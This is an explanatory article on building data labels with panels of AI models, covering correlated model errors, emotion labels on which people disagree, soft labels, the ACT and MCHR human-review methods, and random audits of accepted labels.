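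They tested this on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions with 12 models to choose from. A panel of the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had an error rate of 17.0%. The recommended method chose two OpenAI models and then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for an error rate of 16.3%. A rule that penalised any similarity in the answers did worse. It chose Llama 3.1 8B second, although that model was right only 66% of the time, and the error rate of its panels never fell below about 17.3%.

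These differences are small, and GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% in one run. Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far more models could help. If each of an unlimited number of models has accuracy α, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then even the best possible voting rule has an error rate of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution (the bell curve), and ρ describes hidden bell-curve variables behind the errors, so it isn't the same as phi. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.55, the average in their medical data, the error rate can never fall below about 13%. One model has an error rate of 20%, so an infinite panel would remove only about a third of the errors.

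Their method also needs reference labels, which it used for 80% of the questions to estimate how the models' answers relate to the truth. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to pick diverse models without labels for the task. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compress together. Compression programs save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effect of length and of which characters appear, they shuffled the characters and subtracted the value predicted from the shuffled texts.

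Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure made the same mistakes somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. By majority vote, panels of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for random panels of equally accurate models. No answer had three votes on the remaining questions, about 16.2 per 100 for the diverse panels and 15.7 for the random ones. A builder could send these questions to a person.

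The comparison with equally accurate panels matters because it is easy to make a panel more diverse by making it less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues examined this trade-off with 15 models that judged whether claims were true, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgements it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

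## Emotions in images: labels on which people themselves disagree

The voting rules so far all assume that each item has one right label, which may not hold for the feelings an image evokes. A photograph of a storm can frighten one viewer and awe another, and neither is mistaken. A panel of models can still agree on a label for the photograph, but it is less clear what would make that label right.

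### Twenty people per image

In *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) collected labels that preserve these differences. They showed each of 10,344 images from two older datasets to 20 crowd workers, who ticked every emotion they felt from a list of eight (amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness) or chose "none of the above". Because workers reported their own feelings, a photograph of a crying baby could get votes for amusement.

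The dataset uses the number of votes for an emotion as a measure of its strength, because workers did not rate how strongly they felt it. Vote counts measure how common a feeling is, so a picture that mildly amuses 15 people scores higher for amusement than one that five people find hilarious. The workers cast 236,998 votes, about 1.15 per person per image, so people usually chose a single emotion and most of the variation was between people.

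The most popular emotion got more than ten of the 20 votes on only 47.4% of the images. Under DDEP's more-than-half rule, the other images would have no emotion label. Chen and colleagues call the emotion with the most votes the dominant one, and 9.3% of images have a tie for dominant emotion.

Workers labelling the older datasets saw one suggested emotion per image and said whether they felt it, so an image could be labelled "anger" even if more people would have chosen fear. The new dominant emotion matches the old label on only 48.5% of the images. This is partly by design, since at least one of three AI models had rejected the old label for about half of the images.

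In a follow-up, 50 people per image compared the old and new labels on 120 images where the new label led by at least seven votes. They preferred the new label in 56.6% of answers and the old one in 29.5%. Even when one emotion has a clear lead, a sizeable minority of people feel something else.

### How well models predict the votes

Eleven models answered a separate question for each emotion, such as whether they "think this image will make people feel" awe. They gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and the emotion with the highest confidence counted as the prediction. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the correlation between the models' confidences and the human votes.

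| Labeller | Predicts the dominant emotion | Correlation with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.6% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 26.5% | 0.35 |
| Half of the workers against the other half | not reported | 0.70 |

A single worker might not do much better than GPT-5's 51%. On the median image the dominant emotion had ten votes or fewer, so a worker picked at random would have chosen it roughly half the time. But the models had a different task, which was to predict what a crowd would feel, and somebody who knew the crowd well could score far above 51%.

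The human correlation of 0.70 compares the votes of ten people with those of ten others, and votes from so few people are noisy, so the models' similar correlations may overstate how close they are to people. In a separate test on 90 images, the votes of 20 people had a correlation of 0.84 with the votes of at least 193. Correlation also ignores the size of the scores. On other measures in the paper, the models are further behind people, but it is hard to tell how far because one table gives GPT-5 a Wasserstein distance of 0.240 and another gives 0.145 for what should be the same predictions.

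The wording of the question may account for some of the gap. A model that expects six people in 20 to feel fear could reasonably be 95% confident that the image "will make people feel" fear. The test then compares 95% with 30%.

But the models also misjudge people. One image shows a statue beside a grave in a cemetery:

| | Contentment | Awe | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' votes, out of 20 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
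| GPT-4o, out of 100 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| GPT-5.1, out of 100 | 10 | 55 | 85 | 65 |

Both models predicted sadness, which is also the label in the older dataset. A panel of these two models would be unanimous, but only a quarter of the workers felt sadness.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models improve when they read one another's answers, as a stronger model might do with doubtful items. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each saw the yes-or-no answers and reasons of all three, argued for and against each answer, and then answered again. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 47.0% and Gemini's from 43.6% to 41.5%, while Claude's rose from 35.1% to 38.3%. All three models' answers also correlated less with the human votes.

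In one case, 15 of 20 workers felt disgust at a pile of crushed cans around a recycling bin. GPT-5 first gave disgust 70, then lowered it to 35 after reading the other models' arguments. Such discussion can help when there is a fact to get right, but the models' arguments don't change how many people feel disgust at the picture.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose ten people look at the photograph of the storm, and six feel fear and four feel awe. All ten models on a panel vote "fear." The majority labels match, so a test against majority labels counts the panel as correct.

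Every model in the panel chose fear, while 60% of people chose fear and 40% chose awe. The human votes have an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two labels, while the panel's votes have an entropy of 0. A quality score based on agreement would therefore rate this label as one of the best in the dataset. It would give one of the worst scores to a panel that split 6 to 4 in favor of fear, even though that panel would match the human votes exactly.

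These losses add up when someone counts labels. In a collection of 100 such photographs, every majority label would be fear, even though 40% of the responses were awe. A detector trained on those labels would also learn to predict fear with too much confidence.

### Soft labels

A builder can preserve the disagreement by keeping a soft label, which records the whole distribution over emotions (such as 60% fear and 40% awe) instead of only the winner. This is easy with 20 human votes per image. With models, the builder has to decide how to combine their answers, and the obvious options are to average their probability estimates or to count one vote from each.

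*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) compares the two on a different kind of question. Its models receive a video, a sound recording or a text, plus a claim, and estimate the probability that the claim is true. Four people made the same estimates for claims about videos of ten news events. To make training labels, the researchers asked a model the same question five times and combined its estimates.

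Suppose the estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6. Under the voting method, "true" wins because three estimates are above 0.5, and the label is the average of those three, 0.8. The two low estimates count as votes but don't otherwise affect the label.

The table shows the mean squared error against the human estimates (lower is better) and the agreement with them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (higher is better). "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer.

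| Model | Error, one answer | Error, vote | Error, average | Alpha, vote | Alpha, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 0.037 | 0.00087 | 0.000016 | 0.608 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.215 | 0.000068 | 0.067 | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 0.010 | 0.000059 | 0.000024 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

Averaging had the smaller error for three of the four models, all but Qwen3-Omni without thinking. But some of these errors are too small to believe. An error of 0.000016 means the typical estimate was within half a percentage point of the human one, yet the same estimates were on the wrong side of 50% for 14% of the claims. Both can be true only if people's estimates for those claims were within about one point of 50%, but the paper describes human estimates as mostly close to 0 or 1. Perhaps the published errors compare averages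 over all claims.

Alpha is probably the safer measure. By alpha, averaging is better for the two thinking models and makes almost no difference for the other two. Averaging is therefore a sensible default, though this is weak evidence for it. Combining several answers did seem to help. When the researchers trained their own small model on single answers instead of five-answer averages, its accuracy on claims that needed both sound and pictures fell from 70.1% to 56.1%.

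A soft label made this way describes one model's uncertainty about a claim, not the share of viewers who would agree with it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of estimating how people's labels are distributed, using texts that several people had labelled for emotion, hate speech or helpfulness. They either asked a model what proportion of people would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Asking for the proportion came closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of 120 comparisons, and in 98.3% of comparisons on the most contested texts. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority label.

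A panel vote also relies on counting, so it probably has the same weakness. To estimate how many viewers would feel awe, a builder should ask each model for that number and average the replies. Human data may be better still, since small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large models on most of the emotion tests.

### Do models split where people split?

Counting votes would still be useful if models disagreed about the same items as people, and to some extent they do. For Kohli's nine judges, the entropy of the panel's votes had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of 100 human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that people agreed more on texts where a model's probability was concentrated on one label. This held for two models on the BABE texts, but only weakly and unevenly for a third, Qwen3-32B.

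Emotions seem to be harder. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. The correlation between model entropy and human entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model trained on human labels from the same dataset. The models did much better on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, than on approval or realisation, which usually have to be inferred from context.

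The pattern is similar for images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight image classifiers on photographs of faces and everyday objects. A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.55, and disagreement between models tracked it only slightly better. People gave a third of the faces more than one valid label, while the models converged on one.

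*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared how people and vision-language models answered the same inference questions, once with a text and once with an image. With images, the models were less accurate and their answers were further from the distribution of human answers. Their uncertainty was only weakly related to people's. Disagreement among a panel of models is therefore a reason to suspect that people would disagree too, but a unanimous vote is weak evidence that they would agree.

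### An ambiguous item or a weak panel

Low agreement among models may mean that the item is ambiguous and careful people would also disagree, or that the panel is weak and some models misread something that people see clearly.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* supports the first explanation for political texts. On the more reliable tasks, models matched a third person about 89% of the time when two other people agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) has a case that fits the second, in which models rated how emotionally aroused speakers were in videos. On acted clips, the models were nearly as reliable as people. On speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, the averaged human ratings were still highly reliable, but the models' ratings correlated with them moderately at best. Most of the models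 also underrated men's arousal more than women's.

Votes from the models can't distinguish these cases, but several independent human labels per item can:

| | Models agree | Models split |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | Easy item, or a shared mistake if the labels differ | Weak panel or a bad prompt |
| **People split** | Panel hides a real disagreement | Ambiguous item |

Detecting disagreement about an image's emotion takes more than two or three people. If viewers in general split 60 to 40 between fear and awe, three people picked at random will all agree 28% of the time, and the image will look unambiguous. Five people will all agree 9% of the time.

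Human raters should also get the same input as the models. In the parliamentary data, arousal ratings from people who read transcripts correlated at only 0.12 with ratings from people who watched the videos. A text-only model may therefore disagree with viewers because it lacks the information in the video.

Two further checks help explain why people disagree. Showing the same image to the same person a few weeks later separates careless answers from stable differences. Rewriting the codebook, which helped the political scientists agree, shows whether the instructions were unclear. A better codebook can help less with evoked emotions, because no rule can determine what a viewer feels.

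When ambiguity remains, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends reporting a range. Suppose that of 1,000 texts, 300 clearly express fear, 500 clearly don't, and 200 are ambiguous. The share that expresses fear is between 30% and 50%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous texts. A range is less satisfying than a single figure, but it doesn't depend on 200 arbitrary choices.

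### What a good emotion label matches

"Label quality" can mean at least three things here, and the models' unanimous vote of "fear" for the storm image scores differently on each. The vote matches the majority label, differs from the distribution of viewers' answers by 40 percentage points, and matches what six of the ten viewers said they felt. A soft label of 60% fear and 40% awe would match the distribution exactly, but it still wouldn't show which four viewers felt awe.

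The votes in *MultiEmo-Bench* are people's reports of their own feelings, so the distribution is first-hand evidence. DDEP's emotion labels instead describe the person in the video, and outside observers may agree with one another and still be wrong about that person.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared observers' ratings of the emotions in recorded monologues with the ratings speakers gave themselves afterwards. It used a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The coefficient between observers and speakers was −0.18 for how calm or excited the speaker felt and 0.35 for how negative or positive. A speech model trained on observers' labels reached 0.48 against observers' ratings of excitement but only 0.03 against the speakers' own, a gap that better agreement among observers would not have closed.

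Observers' ratings were closer to the actors' own when the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings (0.56 for excitement and 0.78 for positivity). But this may be because watching a recording puts actors in the observer's position.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions that authors reported for their own posts with majority votes by other people and by language models. Kappa with the authors' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, so a low score against human annotators doesn't always mean that a model is further from what the author felt.

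Outside labels may be more trustworthy when the content matters personally to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues sorted recordings by how much the content seemed to matter to the speaker. The best model's agreement with speakers' own ratings of positivity reached 0.7 or 0.8 for the most personal recordings and was close to zero for the least personal. A language model assigned the relevance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. Someone labelling interviews could test this by asking participants to rate their feelings for a few answers, some personal and some not.

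## ACT: choosing which labels people should check

Builders need human labels to find out which of a panel's labels are wrong, but they can rarely afford to have people label everything, so they have to choose which items people will see. ACT (Annotation with Critical Thinking) asks a model to look for mistakes in each label and sends the most suspicious labels to people. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi et al., 2025) tested this method on images, tweets and medical scans.

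### Asking a model to criticise a label

A multimodal model first labels every item. A critic, which can be the same model or a different one, then receives each item with its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. Those probabilities determine which items people review, and people's labels replace the model's on those items.

For an image, the critic's prompt lists the possible labels, gives the chosen one and asks for an error probability to three decimal places. Lin and colleagues also tried asking for one of five levels from "correct" to "incorrect", and having the critic attack the labeller's reasoning. The best results usually came from asking for step-by-step reasoning before the probability. With an open-weight model, a builder can instead ask whether the label is wrong and compare the probabilities that the model computes for the two possible answers:

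error probability = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

On two of the six datasets, this worked better than simply asking for a number. It did not on the other four, partly because the strongest models at the time did not provide such probabilities.

Critics did slightly better when they were a different model from the labeller. On 940 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, GPT-4o got 283 labels wrong. When people checked 283 labels, GPT-4o's own criticism led them to 160 of the errors. Criticism from each of five other models led them to between 149 and 170, and choosing labels at random led them to 85. Lin and colleagues recommend testing the available models on a small set of human labels, then using the best as the labeller and the second best as the critic.

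### Spending the human budget

Suppose there are 1,000 clips and people can check 100. The critic gives 100 clips an error probability of 0.6 and the other 900 a probability of 0.05. If those figures are accurate, about 60 of the first 100 clips and 45 of the other 900 have wrong labels.

Under a rule called normalisation, each clip's chance of a check is proportional to its error probability:

πᵢ = B · εᵢ / Σεⱼ,

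where B is the budget, εᵢ is the error probability of clip i, and the sum runs over all the clips. The sum here is 105, so a suspicious clip has a 57% chance and any other clip 4.8%. People would check about 57 suspicious clips and 43 others, and correct about 36 errors in total. Thresholding instead sends people the clips with the highest error probabilities. They would check all 100 suspicious clips and correct 60 errors. ACT's third rule, exponential weighting, is a threshold with a softened edge.

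Thresholding is clearly better at cleaning the labels, but it leaves the other 900 clips unchecked, so their 45 errors stay hidden. Normalisation finds only about two of those 45, but because it picks clips by chance, those two can represent the rest when someone trains a detector on the labels.

### Reweighting the training loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly a detector's answers fit the labels. For one clip, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gives to the clip's label. ACT replaces the average loss with

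L = (1/N) · Σ [ mᵢ + (hᵢ − mᵢ) · δᵢ / πᵢ ],

where N is the number of clips, mᵢ is the loss against the model's label, hᵢ is the loss against the human label, and δᵢ is 1 if a person checked the clip and 0 if not.

For example, one of the 45 hidden errors is a frightened speaker whom the model labelled "neutral". The detector gives "neutral" a probability of 0.8 and "fear" 0.2, so m is 0.22 and h is 1.61. The chance that a person checks this label is 1 in 21.

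| | Chance | Loss for this clip |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks it | 1/21 | 0.22 + 1.39 × 21 = 29.3 |
| Nobody checks it | 20/21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.61 |

The average is the loss the correct label would have given. Each correction counts 21 times because, for every such clip people check, about 20 similar ones go unchecked. The two errors people find among the 900 clips therefore represent roughly all 45.

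Zrnic and Candès (2024) introduced the method in *Active Statistical Inference* and proved that it works for convex losses if every item has some chance of a check. Thresholding breaks that condition because it gives the 900 unsuspicious clips no chance of a check. The frightened speaker therefore always contributes 0.22 and never 1.61, and the formula uses the human label where there is one and the model's label everywhere else.

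Lin and colleagues nevertheless recommend thresholding for its simplicity, and they describe the ACT loss as unbiased without making an exception for thresholding. They also give an upper bound on how far the trained model can be from one trained on correct labels. This bound is zero for thresholding, which cannot be right when wrong labels remain in the data.

Normalisation meets the condition but can make training unstable, because a single clip with a loss of 29 outweighs dozens of ordinary ones. The detector can also lower the loss without limit by pushing the probability of "neutral" on that clip towards zero. This may be why normalisation did badly, giving worse detectors than the uncorrected machine labels on all three image datasets. On photographs of 196 models of car, its accuracy was 11.5%, against 83.7% with the uncorrected labels.

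Zrnic and Candès limit the problem by choosing some of the clips to check uniformly at random. If 50 of the 100 checks are spread evenly at random over the 1,000 clips, every clip has at least a 5% chance of being checked, and no correction can count more than 20 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) looks for a mixture that is never worse than uniform checking, even if the model's uncertainty scores are poor. None of ACT's three rules includes such a mixture.

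### Results on six datasets

In the main experiments, GPT-4o both labelled the items and criticised the labels. Lin and colleagues set the budget for human checks equal to the number of labels GPT-4o had got wrong, so a perfect critic would have led people to every error. They then trained small models on the resulting labels and tested them against human labels. The table uses the thresholding rule, and the last three columns give the trained model's accuracy in per cent. Because the budget equals the number of errors, each check of a correct label leaves one wrong label in the data. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the paper's counts on this basis.

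| Dataset | Items people checked | Errors found | Labels still wrong | Trained on machine labels | Trained on ACT labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday images) | 11.5% | 51% | 5.6% | 81.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 21.8% | 51% | 10.7% | 82.9 | 89.2 | 93.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 24% | 7.3% | 83.7 | 86.0 | 87.9 |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 48% | 9.3% | 79.0 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
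| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 39% | 20.7% | 60.7 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 30.2% | 57% | 13.1% | 61.0 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

People labelled between a tenth and a third of the items, which saved 66% to 90% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels scored 0.4 to 3.9 points lower than those trained on human labels. The gaps reported in the paper are slightly smaller, at 0.08 to 3.28 points, because they use the better of thresholding and exponential weighting for each dataset. For irony and radiology, the gap is smaller than the typical difference between repeated training runs on human labels.

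Correcting labels accounts for only part of the gain. The ACT loss also has a setting that reduces the weight of the machine labels to as little as 60%. Without it, thresholding is the same as ordinary training on the mixed labels, which scored 85.6 on CIFAR10 and 61.8 on VQA-RAD, compared with 88.0 and 67.0 with the setting. Giving less weight to unchecked labels seems useful and easy to do, however the labels to check were chosen.

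A builder would not know the number of errors in advance, so Lin and colleagues advise estimating it from a sample and adding a buffer. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap on four of the six datasets. For CIFAR10 they put the cost at $600, against $4,000 for labelling everything by hand at eight cents an image. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer errors.

### Using votes to choose

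GuardTrace-VL (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects unsafe content in the reasoning of multimodal models, which can include harmful instructions even if the final answer is harmless. Three multimodal models rated each training example as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Each example had a question, the full reasoning and an answer, and usually an image. The final training set has 4,625 examples with unanimous votes, 4,950 with two votes to one, and 287 for which each model gave a different rating. Three experts labelled only those 287, so the other 97% of the labels come from the models' votes.

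On 150 random test items, the vote matched expert labels 95.3% of the time. A single stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, matched them 96.0% of the time, so the vote had no clear advantage over it. With only 150 items, the vote's true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 91% to 98%. Its measured accuracy may also be too high, because the expert labels began as votes that the experts then audited, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people often adopt a label suggested to them. The accuracy of the 4,950 two-to-one labels, which are presumably weaker, is not reported separately.

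Xiang and colleagues also argue that the three models have diverse perspectives, because the similarity between pairs was only 0.30 to 0.40 on 500 items where the models split two to one. But on each such item exactly one of the three pairs agrees, so choosing these items guarantees an average agreement of about one third. The sample also excludes every case in which all three models made the same mistake.

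MCHR (Multi-LLM Consensus with Human Review) sends a larger share of items to people. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to classify 2,770 code files. People reviewed a file if the models reached no consensus, or if two agreed but with a confidence below 0.8. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from deciding whether a file was JavaScript to inventing a category for files that fit none of the existing ones.

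| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files sent to people | 0 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 67.2 |
| Accuracy of labels accepted without review | 99.1 | 95.2 | 91.5 | 83.6 |
| Accuracy of reviewed labels | none reviewed | 96.7 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Accuracy overall | 98.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 |
| Best single model | 98.6 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 45.2 |

Yuan and colleagues report that the pipeline cut labelling time by 32% to 100%. These figures closely track the share of files that people did not review, so they seem to be estimates based on the assumption that reviewing a file takes as long as labelling it from scratch. Reading three models' arguments first might make a reviewer faster or slower.

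The overall accuracy at level 4 does not fit the rows above it. If 67.2% of the labels were 96.0% accurate and the rest 83.6%, the total should be 91.9%, not 85.5%. People supplied two-thirds of the labels at that level, so the large lead over the best single model is unsurprising. The three developers who made the reference labels could use AI tools, which may have made those labels more similar to the models'.

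### Errors that no one is sent

If people check only the items on which models disagree, they never see the mistakes that all the models share. Kohli's panel was wrong on about one in eleven of its unanimous labels. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, also found dependent errors when three language models judged from short descriptions whether grants to US universities were for research. All three differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled texts, whereas independent errors would have produced an expected 0.2%. Because the models could also answer that a text was unclear, they may have given different wrong answers on some of these texts, which a vote would have flagged.

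Models share errors more often on some types of question than on others. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models agreed with one another against the reference label on 4.4% to 6.8% of maths and reasoning questions, but on 14.4% of questions about fine visual detail. An error rate measured for unanimous labels on one type of question may therefore not hold for another.

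*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagree most on texts that divide people. Reviewers who check disagreements therefore also get a disproportionate share of ambiguous items, and one reviewer's answer to such an item may not be enough to settle its label. But ambiguity does not always make models disagree. In *LR-Robot* (2026), a system for literature reviews, five models classified papers from their abstracts, and all five tended to fail on the same papers. The system's developers attribute this to abstracts that are vague or belong in more than one category. If the models also chose the same wrong category, checking only disagreements would miss these papers.

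As with DDEP's experts, results on the checked items cannot show how many of the unchecked labels are wrong. If a panel is unanimous on 800 of 1,000 clips and people correctly label the other 200, the dataset is 99.2% accurate when 99% of the unanimous labels are right and 84% accurate when only 80% are, yet the people's labels could be the same in both cases.

ACT's critic can in principle flag a label that a whole panel would agree on, but it often misses the labeller's mistakes. On the car photographs, it led people to only a quarter of GPT-4o's errors. The best of the other critics led them to about a third.

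The remedy is to keep part of the budget for checking items drawn at random from those the pipeline would accept. If every item has a known chance of being checked, the results also give an estimate of the error rate with a confidence interval. Yuan and colleagues list random checks of accepted items among MCHR's quality controls but do not report the results.

The choice can also consider how much each label matters. In Koomullil's data, the word "Education" is the stated purpose of 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so mislabelling it would do more damage than thousands of mistakes on rare texts. The study tested a policy that gives texts a higher chance of review if they cover more money and the models seem more likely to be wrong. With 100 human labels, the typical error in the estimated research total was 42% lower than when the chance depended on money alone. However, the confidence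 intervals were too narrow unless every text had some minimum chance of review.

### Judging labels by the model trained on them

Another way to judge labels is to train a model on them and see how well it does. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, did this for a pipeline called TagLLM, which lists the objects in a photograph. A vision-language model first picks likely objects from groups of options, then answers a yes-or-no question about each one, with ambiguous names clarified (for example, specifying that "tie" means a necktie).

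The trained model's score is its mean average precision (mAP). For each category, this measures how high the images containing the object rank when the model sorts all images by how likely they are to contain it. The table covers about 104,000 images from the Objects365 dataset, and all figures are percentages.

| How the labels were made | Machine tags that match human tags | Human tags found | mAP of the trained model |
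|---|---|---|---|
| Options from a list | 40.0 | 84.3 | 43.5 |
| Yes or no for every category | 53.6 | 73.5 | 44.9 |
| TagLLM | 67.6 | 67.9 | 47.1 |
| People | | | about 48.5 |

A model trained on TagLLM's labels scored only 1.4 points below one trained on human labels, although about a third of TagLLM's tags did not match the human ones. Of the tags in the labels from a list, 60% were unmatched, but the model trained on them was still only about five points behind. Counting objects with those labels would have given 2.1 times the human total.

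Some of the mismatch comes from human mistakes. Objects365 has many categories that are hard to recognise, and for some of them, models trained on the machine labels did better than models trained on the human labels. But there are also good reasons why a model trained on many wrong labels can score well.

Training can work well despite scattered label errors. Suppose a fifth of the clips that show fear are labelled "neutral", for no consistent reason. "Fear" is still the most common label for clips of that kind, so a detector will usually learn to answer "fear". On the irony dataset, about one in five of ACT's labels was still wrong, but the trained model was just two points behind. The labels are therefore much more useful for training an irony detector than for finding out which of these tweets are ironic.

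The scoring method can also hide errors. mAP depends only on the order in which a model ranks images, so a model trained on labels with far too many tags can be overconfident about every object without lowering its mAP. Better labels don't always give the trained model a higher score. On the COCO 2014 images, labels from a list of options matched the human labels better than those of an older tagger, RAM++ (an F1 per category of 78.6 against 73.0), but the model trained on them scored slightly lower (78.8 against 79.1).

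Xie and colleagues also applied TagLLM to 123,403 images with no human labels. Their only test of these tags was to train models on them and score the models on a separate set of images that people had labelled. This could show which method produced the most useful training data, but not how many of the 123,403 images had wrong tags.

Errors in the same direction are more dangerous, because a detector learns them and they may not show up even in a test against human labels. Suppose a panel labels older faces as angry too often and the detector does the same. If older faces make up 5% of the test set and the detector gets an extra 20% of them wrong, its accuracy falls by one percentage point, about as much as it varied between training runs on CIFAR10. Separate scores for older and younger faces would reveal the bias if the test set had enough human-labelled faces in each group.

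## What a random sample of human checks can guarantee

Errors that lean in one direction can change what a researcher concludes from the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, all with human labels, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

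A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The overall risk in the table is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the human labels show no significant difference and one for cases where they do. All figures are percentages.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
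|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but they were no better at avoiding false ones. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference that isn't there about one time in 20. Tests on GPT-4o's labels did so more than one time in four, as did tests on the smallest Llama's labels. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the overall risk by only five percentage points.

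Some of these errors are borderline. For example, the study counts a false difference if the human labels give a p value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04. The risk of a false difference came close to 70% when the human labels only just missed significance, but it was still substantial when they missed it by a wide margin. Even on a task where the models' labels reached an F1 of 0.96 against the human labels, they led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

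All 18 models are well behind the best of late 2026. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that the problem persists with newer models, because even frontier models disagree, so a researcher's estimate depends on which model did the labelling. Its example is a model that searches patients' records for harmful reactions to a drug. The estimated effect of the drug can be trusted only if the model's error rate is the same for treated and untreated patients, for short and long hospital stays, and for patients with and without a reaction.

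Someone who wanted a particular result could also pick a model and prompt that give it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the combinations that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a false one. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

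Using 1,000 randomly drawn human labels and no model labels gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used the models' labels. But many of the datasets are small. One has 1,599 news items, so 1,000 human labels would be 63% of the labels that define the right answer. A researcher with 1,000 human labels for 100,000 clips would miss many more of the differences that a full set of human labels would show.

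### Auditing the labels that nobody checked

The simplest use of human labels is an audit. After the pipeline has finished, a builder draws 300 of the labels it accepted at random and gives those items to people who have not seen the panel's answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n items is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. Finding none therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Surgeons use the same arithmetic for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper limit as 3/n, where n is the sample size, for samples of more than 30.

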